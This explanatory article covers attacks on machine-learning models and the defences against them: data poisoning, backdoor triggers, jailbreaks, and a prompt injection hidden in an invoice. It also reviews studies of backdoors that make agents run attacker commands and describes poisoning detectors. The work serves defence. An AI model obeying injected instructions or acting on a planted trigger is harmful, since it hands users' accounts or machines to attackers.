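# Training-data poisoning detectors and runtime monitors for adversarial inputs: what each detects and when each comes first

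## What are data poisoning, adversarial inputs and extraction attempts?

Data poisoning, adversarial inputs and extraction attempts are three ways of attacking a machine-learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples. An attacker who poisons data adds or alters training examples to change the weights. The other two attacks leave the weights unchanged. An adversarial input is a request crafted to make the finished model err or break its rules. In an extraction attempt, the attacker uses the model's answers to make a working copy of the model or recover pieces of the text it trained on.

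Researchers call this field adversarial machine learning. Its reference vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, by what the attacker can control and knows, and by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability stops people from using the system, one on integrity makes it do its job wrongly, and one on privacy gets restricted information out of it. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the model to do something its owner has forbidden.

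### One model from raw data to daily use

Suppose a bank wants a model to sort its customers' messages. Reports of lost cards go to one team and reports of fraud to another. A third team handles changes of phone number and calls the customer back before changing anything. All other messages go into a routine pile. The bank takes a general language model from an outside developer, trains it further on 20,000 old messages that staff have labelled by hand, and connects it to the bank's app. The app tells each customer which team has their message, and the model drafts a short reply.

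| Stage | What happens to the model | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer gathers text from the web; the bank gathers and labels old messages | Plant or alter examples (data poisoning) |
| Pretraining | The developer trains the general model on the web text | Little directly, but planted text now takes effect, and the model memorises some passages |
| Fine-tuning | The bank trains the model further on its own messages | Poison a much smaller set of examples |
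| Release | The bank installs the model files and opens the app to customers | Supply or swap in tampered files (model poisoning) |
| Use | Customers send messages and the model answers | Send adversarial inputs; extract the model or its training data |

The five stages above are enough for the bank, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists eight, with separate stages for the document stores a model searches, the tools it operates and the maintenance it needs after release.

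A developer's pretraining text comes from so many places that nobody can read it all, so a base model may already contain a fault when it reaches the bank. Vassilev and colleagues report that planted behaviour can survive both a downstream user's fine-tuning and additional safety training. A fault can also arrive in an adapter, a compact set of extra weights that users merge into a model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who publish tampered adapters on a sharing platform for others to download. In this kind of model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights themselves, so the bank could inspect all 20,000 of its messages and find nothing wrong.

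### Poisoning and its three aims

Suppose a contractor supplied 400 of the bank's labelled messages, and someone there tampered with the batch. The form of the tampering depends on that person's goal.

One aim of poisoning is to make the model worse at everything until nobody can rely on it, which NIST calls availability poisoning. Mislabeling 400 scattered messages out of 20,000 would probably not achieve this, since an attacker who only flips labels may need to corrupt a large percentage of the data. Vassilev and colleagues trace availability poisoning to 2006, when researchers demonstrated it against software that generates signatures for computer worms. Two years later, others used doctored training emails to make spam filters reject legitimate mail.

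A targeted attack changes the model's answers on a few chosen cases and leaves the rest unchanged. The contractor's batch might label every phone-number change at one branch as routine. After training on that batch, the model would let those requests skip the call-back, while its overall accuracy would hardly change.

A backdoor ties the error to a trigger. Here the batch contains phone-number requests that include an odd phrase, all labelled routine, and the model learns to associate the phrase with that label. A thief who knows the phrase can later take over an account with a single message. The model behaves normally for everyone else, including the bank's testers. The first published backdoor attack of this kind, BadNets (Gu and colleagues, 2017), used a small patch in the corner of an image as the trigger. Triggers have since become much more abstract. Li and colleagues list single words,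 long text templates, topics and cues that carry over from one language to another, and they prefer to think of a trigger as a class of conditional patterns. Searching for one suspicious string covers only the simplest of these triggers.

Unlike the other two, a backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, once in the training data and again when sending the trigger to the live model, so the bank has two chances to notice.

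Poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance usually shows up in the ordinary accuracy figures, though a bank that notices only after launch has already put the damaged model into use. Targeted poisoning and backdoors barely change those figures. Evidence of them is in the altered weights and in the 400 messages, which may look unlike the others or carry labels that do not fit. Rechecking the labels does not reveal a clean-label attack, in which the attacker controls only the examples and somebody else labels them correctly. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poison forensics, which traces misbehaviour in the live model back to the training examples that caused it. A bank can use this method only if it kept its training data and a record of where each batch came from.

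Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, because the attacker needs some control over training. In the three cases NIST lists, the system kept learning from data that strangers sent it. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016. At about the same time, spammers tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. Someone also fed VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, near-copies of a ransomware family so that it would misclassify that family. A bank that retrains a model every week on new customer messages is exposed to the same kind of attack.

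A model can also change for the worse without an attack. Li and colleagues found in their own experiments that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken an instruction-following model's safety training. A detector would have no malicious examples to find, so the bank would need to test the model's behaviour instead.

### Inputs that make a sound model fail

A thief with no friend at the contractor's can still attack a clean model trained on clean data. The thief writes to the bank to change the phone number on a stolen account, and words the request so that the model files it as routine. This message is an adversarial example, an altered input that makes a deployed model misclassify it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic form, which works on images. The attacker makes changes too small for a person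 to notice and doesn't need access to the training set. Text is harder to alter this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and the altered message must still make the thief's request.

These attacks are common in practice, and many are crude. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else. A study of a commercial phishing-page detector examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. Vassilev and colleagues, who report both cases, note that the phishers used simple image edits such as cropping, masking or blurring rather than optimisation, in which a program searches for the change that best fools the model. Defenders should probably expect simple attacks like these before optimised ones.

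Two further types of adversarial input work because the bank's model follows instructions when it drafts replies. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get past the restrictions on the model's output, for example to make the bank's assistant write a convincing scam letter. A prompt injection hides instructions in content that the model reads. For example, an innocent customer disputing a charge might attach the merchant's invoice and become the victim of an invisible instruction in it to treat the dispute as settled. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and calls it direct when the user types the overriding instructions, which is similar to a jailbreak. Both forms are possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, and nothing reliably distinguishes them.

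The damage an attack can do depends on the model's permissions. Natanzi and Tang give the example of a string of text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) with permission to write to a database. If the bank's assistant could change phone numbers itself, the hidden line in the invoice would be far more useful to a criminal.

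None of these attacks changes the model's weights, so even a thorough examination of the model afterwards will not show that the thief ever wrote to it. The evidence is the message, the model's reply and whatever internal activity the bank recorded while the model processed the message. If the bank keeps no logs, this evidence is lost within a second. Because the weights are unchanged, a bank that catches a crafted message can discard it and keep using the model, whereas a bank that finds poison has to remove the examples and then retrain or otherwise repair the model.

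Some surveys classify attacks differently. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts them by the direction of influence between data and model, so it groups jailbreaks with poisoning because in both the data acts on the model. This scheme is consistent but less useful for someone choosing a defence, who needs to know whether the model itself has changed. Some cases are awkward under any scheme. For example, researchers also speak of "poisoning" the document store that a model searches while it answers, although this doesn't change the model's weights.

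### Taking something out

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to train another model. For example, a rival firm could open a few dozen accounts at the bank, send the app 60,000 invented messages and record which team the app names for each. By training its own model on these pairs, the rival gets a message sorter without paying staff to label data.

NIST uses the term more narrowly, for attempts to learn a model's architecture or parameters. Wang and Luan define it as replicating a proprietary model through a limited number of queries, which is closer to what the bank's rival did. The definitions overlap but describe different losses. Attackers are unlikely to recover the exact weights through queries, and a thief who wants the service rarely needs them, because a copy that performs about as well is enough. But Carlini and colleagues did recover the internal width of commercial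 language models, and one layer of their weights, using only queries. An attacker can also use a copy to develop adversarial inputs in private, then try them on the original, where they often work too.

Training-data extraction attempts to recover the examples a model was trained on. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the right prompt can make them repeat it. Researchers have recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue. Vassilev and colleagues write that, in general, attackers extract more when they already know more, and larger models are more prone to exact repetition. This is a risk for the bank because it fine-tuned its model on real customers' messages, some of which will contain account numbers. Membership inference is a weaker attack that reveals only whether a given record was in the training set.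 That can still be harmful if, for example, the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease.

Any one of the rival's 60,000 messages would pass as a customer's question. The signs of model extraction are the total number of messages and their spread over accounts that have no other business with the bank. The evidence of training-data extraction is in the replies, which the bank can compare with the messages it trained the model on. Vassilev and colleagues list query limits and the detection of suspicious queries among the defences against model extraction, but warn that determined and well-funded attackers can get around them.

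The attacks also affect one another. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning made a model leak more about who was in its training data, and other work in which a backdoor made the model harder to copy.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A tool that looks for any of these traces will miss some attacks and flag some harmless messages. For example, if a monitor checks four malicious and six harmless messages and flags three of the malicious ones and two of the harmless ones, it has missed one attack and raised two false alarms.

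- The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the monitor flags: three out of four, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: two out of six, or 33%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious: three out of five, or 60%.

A buyer can learn almost nothing from a detection rate alone, because a monitor that flagged every message would have detection and false positive rates of 100%.

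Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If the bank receives 10,000 messages a day, still with four malicious ones, and the monitor's two error rates stay the same, it again catches three attacks but now also flags 3,332 harmless messages. Fewer than one alert in a thousand is then genuine. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, the clerks would have to clear about 100 false alarms to catch those three attacks, a precision of roughly 3%. The same arithmetic applies to a poisoning detector searching for a handful of bad examples among the bank's 20,000.

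All of these figures also assume that attackers behave as they did in the test. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. If the people behind the three detected messages learned how the monitor worked and successfully reworded them, its detection rate would fall from 75% to zero, and it would still flag a third of the harmless messages. Adaptive attacks regularly defeat published defences. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated thirteen defences. The second study recommends testing every new defence with attacks built specifically against it. Without such tests, a reported detection rate applies only to attackers who have not studied the tool.

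## How much poisoned data does an attack need, and can it reach a training set?

An experiment published in October 2025 undermined the idea that models become safer from poisoning as their training sets grow. Researchers used to measure attacks on pretraining as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger sets were harder to poison. The contractor in the bank example tampered with 400 of 20,000 messages, or 2%, but nobody could plant 2% of the web. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training text. For a large model, even that is an implausible amount for an attacker to write.

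### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text containing a known number of poisoned documents. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger models got more text, as they would in practice, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

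The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output on 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each successive token is, and text is visibly damaged once it rises by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

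Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Under the older 0.1% assumption, an attacker would have needed 260 million tokens for the same model, or roughly 155,000 such documents. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger training set dilutes the poison but a larger model also learns from fewer examples, and in their results the two effects roughly cancel. In a second experiment, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training.

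### Harmful behaviour and later training

Gibberish output is easy to plant and fairly harmless. In its account of the study, Anthropic writes that the pattern may not hold for larger models, or for backdoors that insert flaws into code or get past safety restrictions, which earlier researchers had found harder to create. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise states that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data on command.

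The study also provides little evidence about what happens when a developer later trains the raw model to be a helpful and safe assistant. In a small test, Souly and colleagues trained the language-switching model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. That test favoured the defender, because the examples opposed exactly the behaviour that the team had planted. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write such targeted examples.

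A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harmful backdoor and followed it through later training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command that gives the attacker control of the user's machine. The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. All the later training data was clean.

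The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, the largest model produced the command for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string in other material placed before the agent, the largest model did so for 10.5%. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's reliability, because Hu and colleagues tried each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if any attempt produced the command. On standard capability tests after pretraining, the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones, so those tests would not have warned the developer.

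The amount of poison mattered a great deal for this backdoor. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500 in a single run with the rare string, and the backdoor fired on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20% in the matching run at the full dose. An intermediate dose gave 0.8%, so the small figures are noisy. Still, the backdoor hardly worked with 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. Their figure is probably best read as the number needed to teach a very simple behaviour to a model that has had no later training.

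### From a web page to a training set

Both teams put their documents straight into the training data. An outsider has to get text onto pages that a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) will visit, and the text then has to survive the developer's processing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often reader comments, which third parties can add to someone else's page, would pass both steps. The researchers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the comments on stored pages from Common Crawl with short test passages, so they touched no live websites. Common Crawl is a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets.

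Their estimate multiplies three probabilities, the last of which combines three filters. The right-hand column follows 100,000 crawled pages through the process.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries reader comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and odd symbols | 28.8% | 704 |
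| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The first factor, 0.034, comes from a scan of 181,857 pages for signs of a comment system. The second, 0.719, accounts for comments that software sometimes discards when it strips out menus and page code. The three filters together let through 5.5%. Multiplying gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

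The filters remove most pages whether or not they contain planted text. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, not much more than the 5.5% that passed with planted text. The filters keep or discard whole pages, so whether a planted comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it.

Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training corpus whose filters they used. The comparison is rough, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages rather than of a finished corpus, and an attacker would have to reach every page with comments to achieve that share. A more useful figure is the number of pages an attacker would have to try in order to place the 250 documents, which is about 190,000 if the pages are chosen at random and the success rate is 0.13%. That is a large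 campaign, though Graf and colleagues think an automated one could manage it.

The true rate could well be lower. A page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers, and in a separate count fewer than a quarter of such pages took comments without an account. Spam protection, which doesn't show up in a stored page, would stop some posts on the rest. Commercial developers also use their own crawlers and filters, which outsiders can't measure.

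Buying advertisements doesn't appear to get an attacker's text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens. The researchers then opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, and most of the advertisements loaded inside frames whose text the crawler couldn't read. The little inline text that appeared contained nothing an advertiser had written.

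Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In a test of this, gibberish poison survived in only 1.2% of documents, so rewriting is a fair defence against the gibberish backdoor, the attack that needs only 250 documents. It is a poor defence against fluent false claims, which survived in 65.3%.

Graf and colleagues used plain claims of this kind to test whether planted comments change a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. The resulting preference was initially about equally strong at every model size. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, then weakened it, more so in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect (a shift of 18.6 percentage points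 fell to 7.4), while the two largest kept less than 15%.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the backdoor persisting better in larger models. The experiments differ in too many ways for either result to refute the other. One planted a general preference that could appear in any answer, and the other planted a command tied to a trigger. The later training also differed, and the model sizes barely overlapped. A developer of a much larger model can't rely on either trend continuing.

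### What has happened outside the laboratory

These experiments show that poisoning is feasible, but the researchers were poisoning their own models. The same is true of a January 2025 test described in ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks*, in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens led to more harmful medical errors. Retellings can blur the difference between such experiments and real attacks. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a US trade press article, says attackers need only post 250 documents online to backdoor a model of any size. Souly and colleagues posted nothing online, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters.

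The strongest evidence from real training sets concerns state media content, which is close to poisoning but may involve no attacker. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set, for text that matched articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24% for some keywords.

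Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the models instead. Given the first half of a phrase distinctive of this state material, widely used models completed it correctly between 3% and almost 10% of the time, which suggests that the material was in their training data. To test the effect of such text, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open model, on 6,400 more of the scripted articles and then put it through ordinary English-language post-training. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the resulting model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time.

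Waight and colleagues call the mechanism conceptually similar to data poisoning but believe the influence so far has been unintentional, because the state wrote for human readers and its text happened to end up in training data. They worry that governments will now influence models on purpose. Smaller languages look especially exposed, since less text is needed to make up a large share of their data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web data in FineWeb, the family of web corpora from which Hu and colleagues took their clean text.

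There is less public evidence about deliberate attempts. ExecutiveGov cites a report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. But a chatbot can cite a page it has just found through a web search, so the citations don't show that the network changed any model's training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who publish corrupted material in the hope that future models will learn from it, but that isn't yet evidence of a damaged model.

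None of these cases is a confirmed, deliberate poisoning of a deployed language model. That is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the victims of a working backdoor may not have noticed it.

### How much protection do commercial pipelines give?

TechRadar also argues that because AI companies filter, clean and review their data, poisoning a commercial chatbot takes far more than a misleading paragraph on Wikipedia. Anthropic writes of its own result that attackers were never short of documents, and that their main difficulty has always been getting those documents into a training set. It adds that attackers must choose their poisoned data first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model.

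Some developers do filter with manipulation in mind. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a multilingual model screened its Russian-language text for state propaganda. They cite the list of state-controlled domains that Latvia's media regulator has restricted, and they also filter by topic because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some subjects.

Blocking known domains would have missed most of the state-matched documents that Waight and colleagues found, because only 12% came from a known government or news site. General quality filters don't help much either, if Dolma 3's are typical, since those passed planted comments at nearly the same rate as real ones. Developers could do better by removing comments before extracting the text, as Graf and colleagues suggest. That would bring the second factor in the Graf estimate close to zero. The counter-view is convincing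 about the difficulty of an attack, since an outsider is unlikely to succeed with any given page and can't check the result until the model comes out. It is less convincing as a claim that existing filters recognise poison.

It also applies mainly to large developers. TechRadar notes that hospitals and banks often train on narrower data with fewer checks. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, again planting the switch to German. In all three cases, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Misrouting a bank's messages is a different task and might need more, but the contractor's batch had 400, and it went into the training set without passing through a crawler or a web filter.

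## What do poisoning detectors look for before and during training?

The bank can check the contractor's 400 messages before training a model on them and again during training. In their survey of multimodal models, Li and colleagues sort poisoning defences by this timing, which also determines how much access the defender needs. Most checks before training need only the data, but many checks during training need the model's weights or internal activity. A bank that fine-tunes through another company's online service may not be able to see either.

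### Provenance records and hashes

A provenance record is the history of a piece of training data: where it came from, who handled it and what they changed. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing division, advises developers to log every change with its author and date, and to keep old versions of their data and models so they can restore them. The bank can use the record to find everything the contractor supplied and retrain without it, but only after something else has raised a suspicion, because the record itself doesn't identify poison.

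A cryptographic hash detects tampering that happens after delivery. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single label in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string under SHA-256, the standard function. The bank computes the hash of each batch on arrival, stores it where the people who handle the data can't edit it, and computes it again just before training. If the two strings differ, the file has changed. A single hash for the batch doesn't show which message was altered, so to find it the bank has to hash each message separately.

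None of this would expose the contractor's batch. The tampering happened before delivery and the file hasn't changed since, so the hashes match.

Hashes matter more for datasets that circulate as lists of links. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how the makers of LAION, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, collected links from web archives and later downloaded the images. Anyone who gains control of a linked address before the download can put a different image there. A hash stored with the link would expose the swap, but it would also fail to match if the site's owner had only resized the picture.

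A record of source sites can also mislead. It may correctly list a respected newspaper as the source of text that was planted in a reader comment, as in the kind of case Graf and colleagues studied, and not written by a journalist.

### Unusual words and labels that don't fit

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a trusted reference set. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built one for fine-tuning data in *Phantom Transfer*. It divides each word's count in the suspect data by its count in the reference set, using a count of one for words missing from the reference set. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged 5% of a separate set of ordinary instructions.

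Suppose the contractor's trigger phrase contains a made-up word that occurs once in each of the 400 tampered messages and nowhere in an equally large archive of older ones. Its ratio is 400 ÷ 1 = 400. The word "account", with 9,000 occurrences in the new messages and 8,500 in the archive, has a ratio of 1.06. The name of a newly launched savings product would also score high, so a person has to review what the filter flags. Counting single words won't reveal a trigger phrase made of common words, and a trigger that is a topic has no fixed wording to count.

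Another check compares each message's label with the labels of similar messages. It uses each message's representation, the list of numbers a model uses to encode it internally. Messages with similar meanings usually have similar representations. For each message, the bank finds the ten others with the closest representations. If nine of them are labeled "phone-number change" but the message is labeled "routine", its label is worth checking.

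*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a nearest-neighbour defence of this kind against clean-label attacks on image classifiers. It can work even when every label looks right to a person, because the poisoned image's representation lies among images of another class. The check is weaker against an attacker who plants many similar items. For example, the contractor's 400 messages share a phrase and a wrong label, so the ten nearest neighbours of each may be other tampered messages.

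A developer can test whether similar inputs have similar captions or written answers, even though these don't come from a fixed list of labels. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for image-text pairs, using encoders that other developers have trained. It finds the images most similar to a given one, then averages the similarity between its caption and theirs. A low average means the caption is out of place among those images. It also measures how often each phrase recurs across the collection, and whether deleting a phrase from a caption makes the caption more like those of similar images.

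An attacker using a small set of examples can change a model only if many of them push it in the same direction, and that repetition tends to leave shared phrases or mismatched neighbours in the data. TraceGuard ranks examples by six measurements of such traces and removes those near the top of several rankings. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples, with no information about the attack or the amount of poison. Li, Xiao and colleagues also report failures against adaptive attackers. The tool also removed examples from collections that contained no poison, which matters because most batches a developer checks will be clean.

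### Review by a language model

A developer can also have a language model judge the examples. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the judge assesses each instruction and its response on five points: fit with the task, whether the response answers the instruction, safety, privacy, and respect for the model's safeguards. The basic judge that Draganov and colleagues tested first reads 1,000 examples and lists suspicious themes, then goes through the full set and removes every example that matches one of them.

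A judge with the bank's labelling rules in its instructions could probably flag a phone-number request marked "routine" as breaking them. It works without a trusted reference set or a training run, but it relies on something being visibly wrong in an individual example. It has little evidence to use when each example is acceptable alone and the harm comes from their combined effect. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the judge and three text anomaly detectors all caught little of the poison.

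### Clusters in a trained model's activity

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both published in 2018, examine training data using a model already trained on it. The bank would train its message sorter on all 20,000 messages, including the poisoned ones, and then study how the sorter represents them.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains why a model's internal activity should help reveal tampered messages. The model labels a genuine routine message as routine because it reads like one, but gives a tampered message the same label because it reads like a phone-number request and contains the trigger. The model's activity just before it answers should reflect this difference.

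To look for it, Chen and colleagues record the activity of the last layer before the output, group the items by label, and compress each record to ten numbers. They then run an algorithm called k-means, which splits each group into two clusters by assigning every item to the nearer of two centres. It produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the developer still has to decide whether either one is suspicious. Chen and colleagues offer three ways of deciding:

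- Compare the sizes. In their experiments, a label with 15% poison split about 85 to 15. Clean labels usually split more evenly, but the worst split 70 to 30.
- Measure how clearly the clusters separate, with a statistic called the silhouette score. Clean labels scored at most 0.11, and eight of the ten poisoned ones scored 0.13 or more. The other two scored 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold would have separated them all.
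- Retrain the model without one cluster and have the new model classify it. If it files most of the removed "routine" messages under phone-number changes, their labels were probably wrong. This worked best, at the cost of another training run.

Most of the tests used images of handwritten digits and road signs. The only text test used short film reviews, with a made-up signature as the trigger in 10% of the reviews labelled negative. The method separated poisoned from clean reviews perfectly, and a list of the smaller cluster's characteristic words included the trigger. The bank's analysts could read such a list in a minute.

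Real categories often contain natural subgroups, which a detector could mistake for poison. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single label, and clustering still separated poison from clean data almost perfectly. Subtle triggers are harder to detect. According to the *Overview of Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned and clean representations don't separate well when the trigger is a single altered pixel in a small photograph.

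### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) removed single-pixel backdoors from photographs of that kind. For each label, they look for poison along the direction in which a small, distant group of representations stands out most.

1. Train a model on all the data, then take the representation rᵢ of each of the label's n items from one of the model's later layers.
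2. Compute the mean m of these representations and subtract it from each one. This centres them.
3. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the centred representations vary most. (In matrix terms, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.)
4. Score each item by the square of its centred representation projected on v: τᵢ = ((rᵢ − m) · v)².
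5. Remove the 1.5εn items with the highest scores, where ε is an upper bound on the share of the label's items that are poisoned.

After doing this for every label, the developer throws the first model away and trains a new one from scratch on the remaining data.

Ten items with two-number representations are enough to follow the calculation. Eight are harmless and two are poisoned.

| Representation | Number of items | After centring | Score |
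|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), harmless | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, 0), harmless | 2 | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| (0, 1), harmless | 2 | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, −1), harmless | 2 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (5, 0), poisoned | 2 | (4, 0) | 16 |

The first coordinates add up to 10, so the mean is (1, 0). After centring, the variance is 4.4 horizontally and 0.4 vertically, so v is the horizontal direction (1, 0). Each item's score is the square of its first centred coordinate, which is 16 for the poisoned items and at most 4 for the others. With ε = 0.2, the method removes 1.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 3 items: both poisoned ones and one of the two harmless items tied at 4. The factor of 1.5 is meant to reduce the chance of leaving poison behind, even though some clean data is lost.

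The direction v points toward the poison because the gap between the two groups adds variance along the line joining them. If Δ is the difference between the group means, the added variance is ε(1 − ε)|Δ|², which here is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 of the 4.4. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups, apart from a small fraction of each, whenever |Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. Here σ² is 0.5, so the squared gap of 25 is above the threshold of 15. If the poisoned share were 2% with the same spread, the threshold would be 150, which requires a gap of about 12 instead of 4. Rarer poison therefore has to lie further from the clean data for the guarantee to apply, though the method may still succeed without it.

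Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small photographs for each of ten labels. They added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the number of images with the target label. In 9 of the 16 main experiments, one round of removal eliminated every poisoned image. In the worst experiment, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same procedure didn't work on raw pixels, so separating poisoned images from clean ones depends on the model having learned to treat the trigger as important.

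A developer has to supply ε, and the bank could easily get it wrong. Its 400 tampered messages make up 2% of the whole set, but they all carry the label "routine". If 10,000 messages carry that label, the tampered ones make up 4% of them. With ε = 0.02, the bank would remove only 300 of the 10,000 and leave at least 100 tampered messages, more than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in a commercial model. With ε = 0.04 for every label, it would remove 1,200 messages across the four labels, at least 800 of them harmless.

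The method also fails when poisoned and clean representations overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the method found no poison in most such tests.

An isolation forest looks for outliers without using labels. It repeatedly cuts the data at random values of randomly chosen coordinates and counts the cuts needed to isolate each item. Unusual items take fewer cuts. Draganov and colleagues applied this method, along with activation clustering and spectral signatures, to fine-tuning data for language models. They obtained the representations from a ready-made sentence encoder, so they didn't need to train on the suspect data. This probably makes detection less effective, because an encoder that has never trained on the poison hasn't learned to amplify the trigger, and the method worked on CIFAR-10 because of that amplification.

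### Examples that a model learns too quickly

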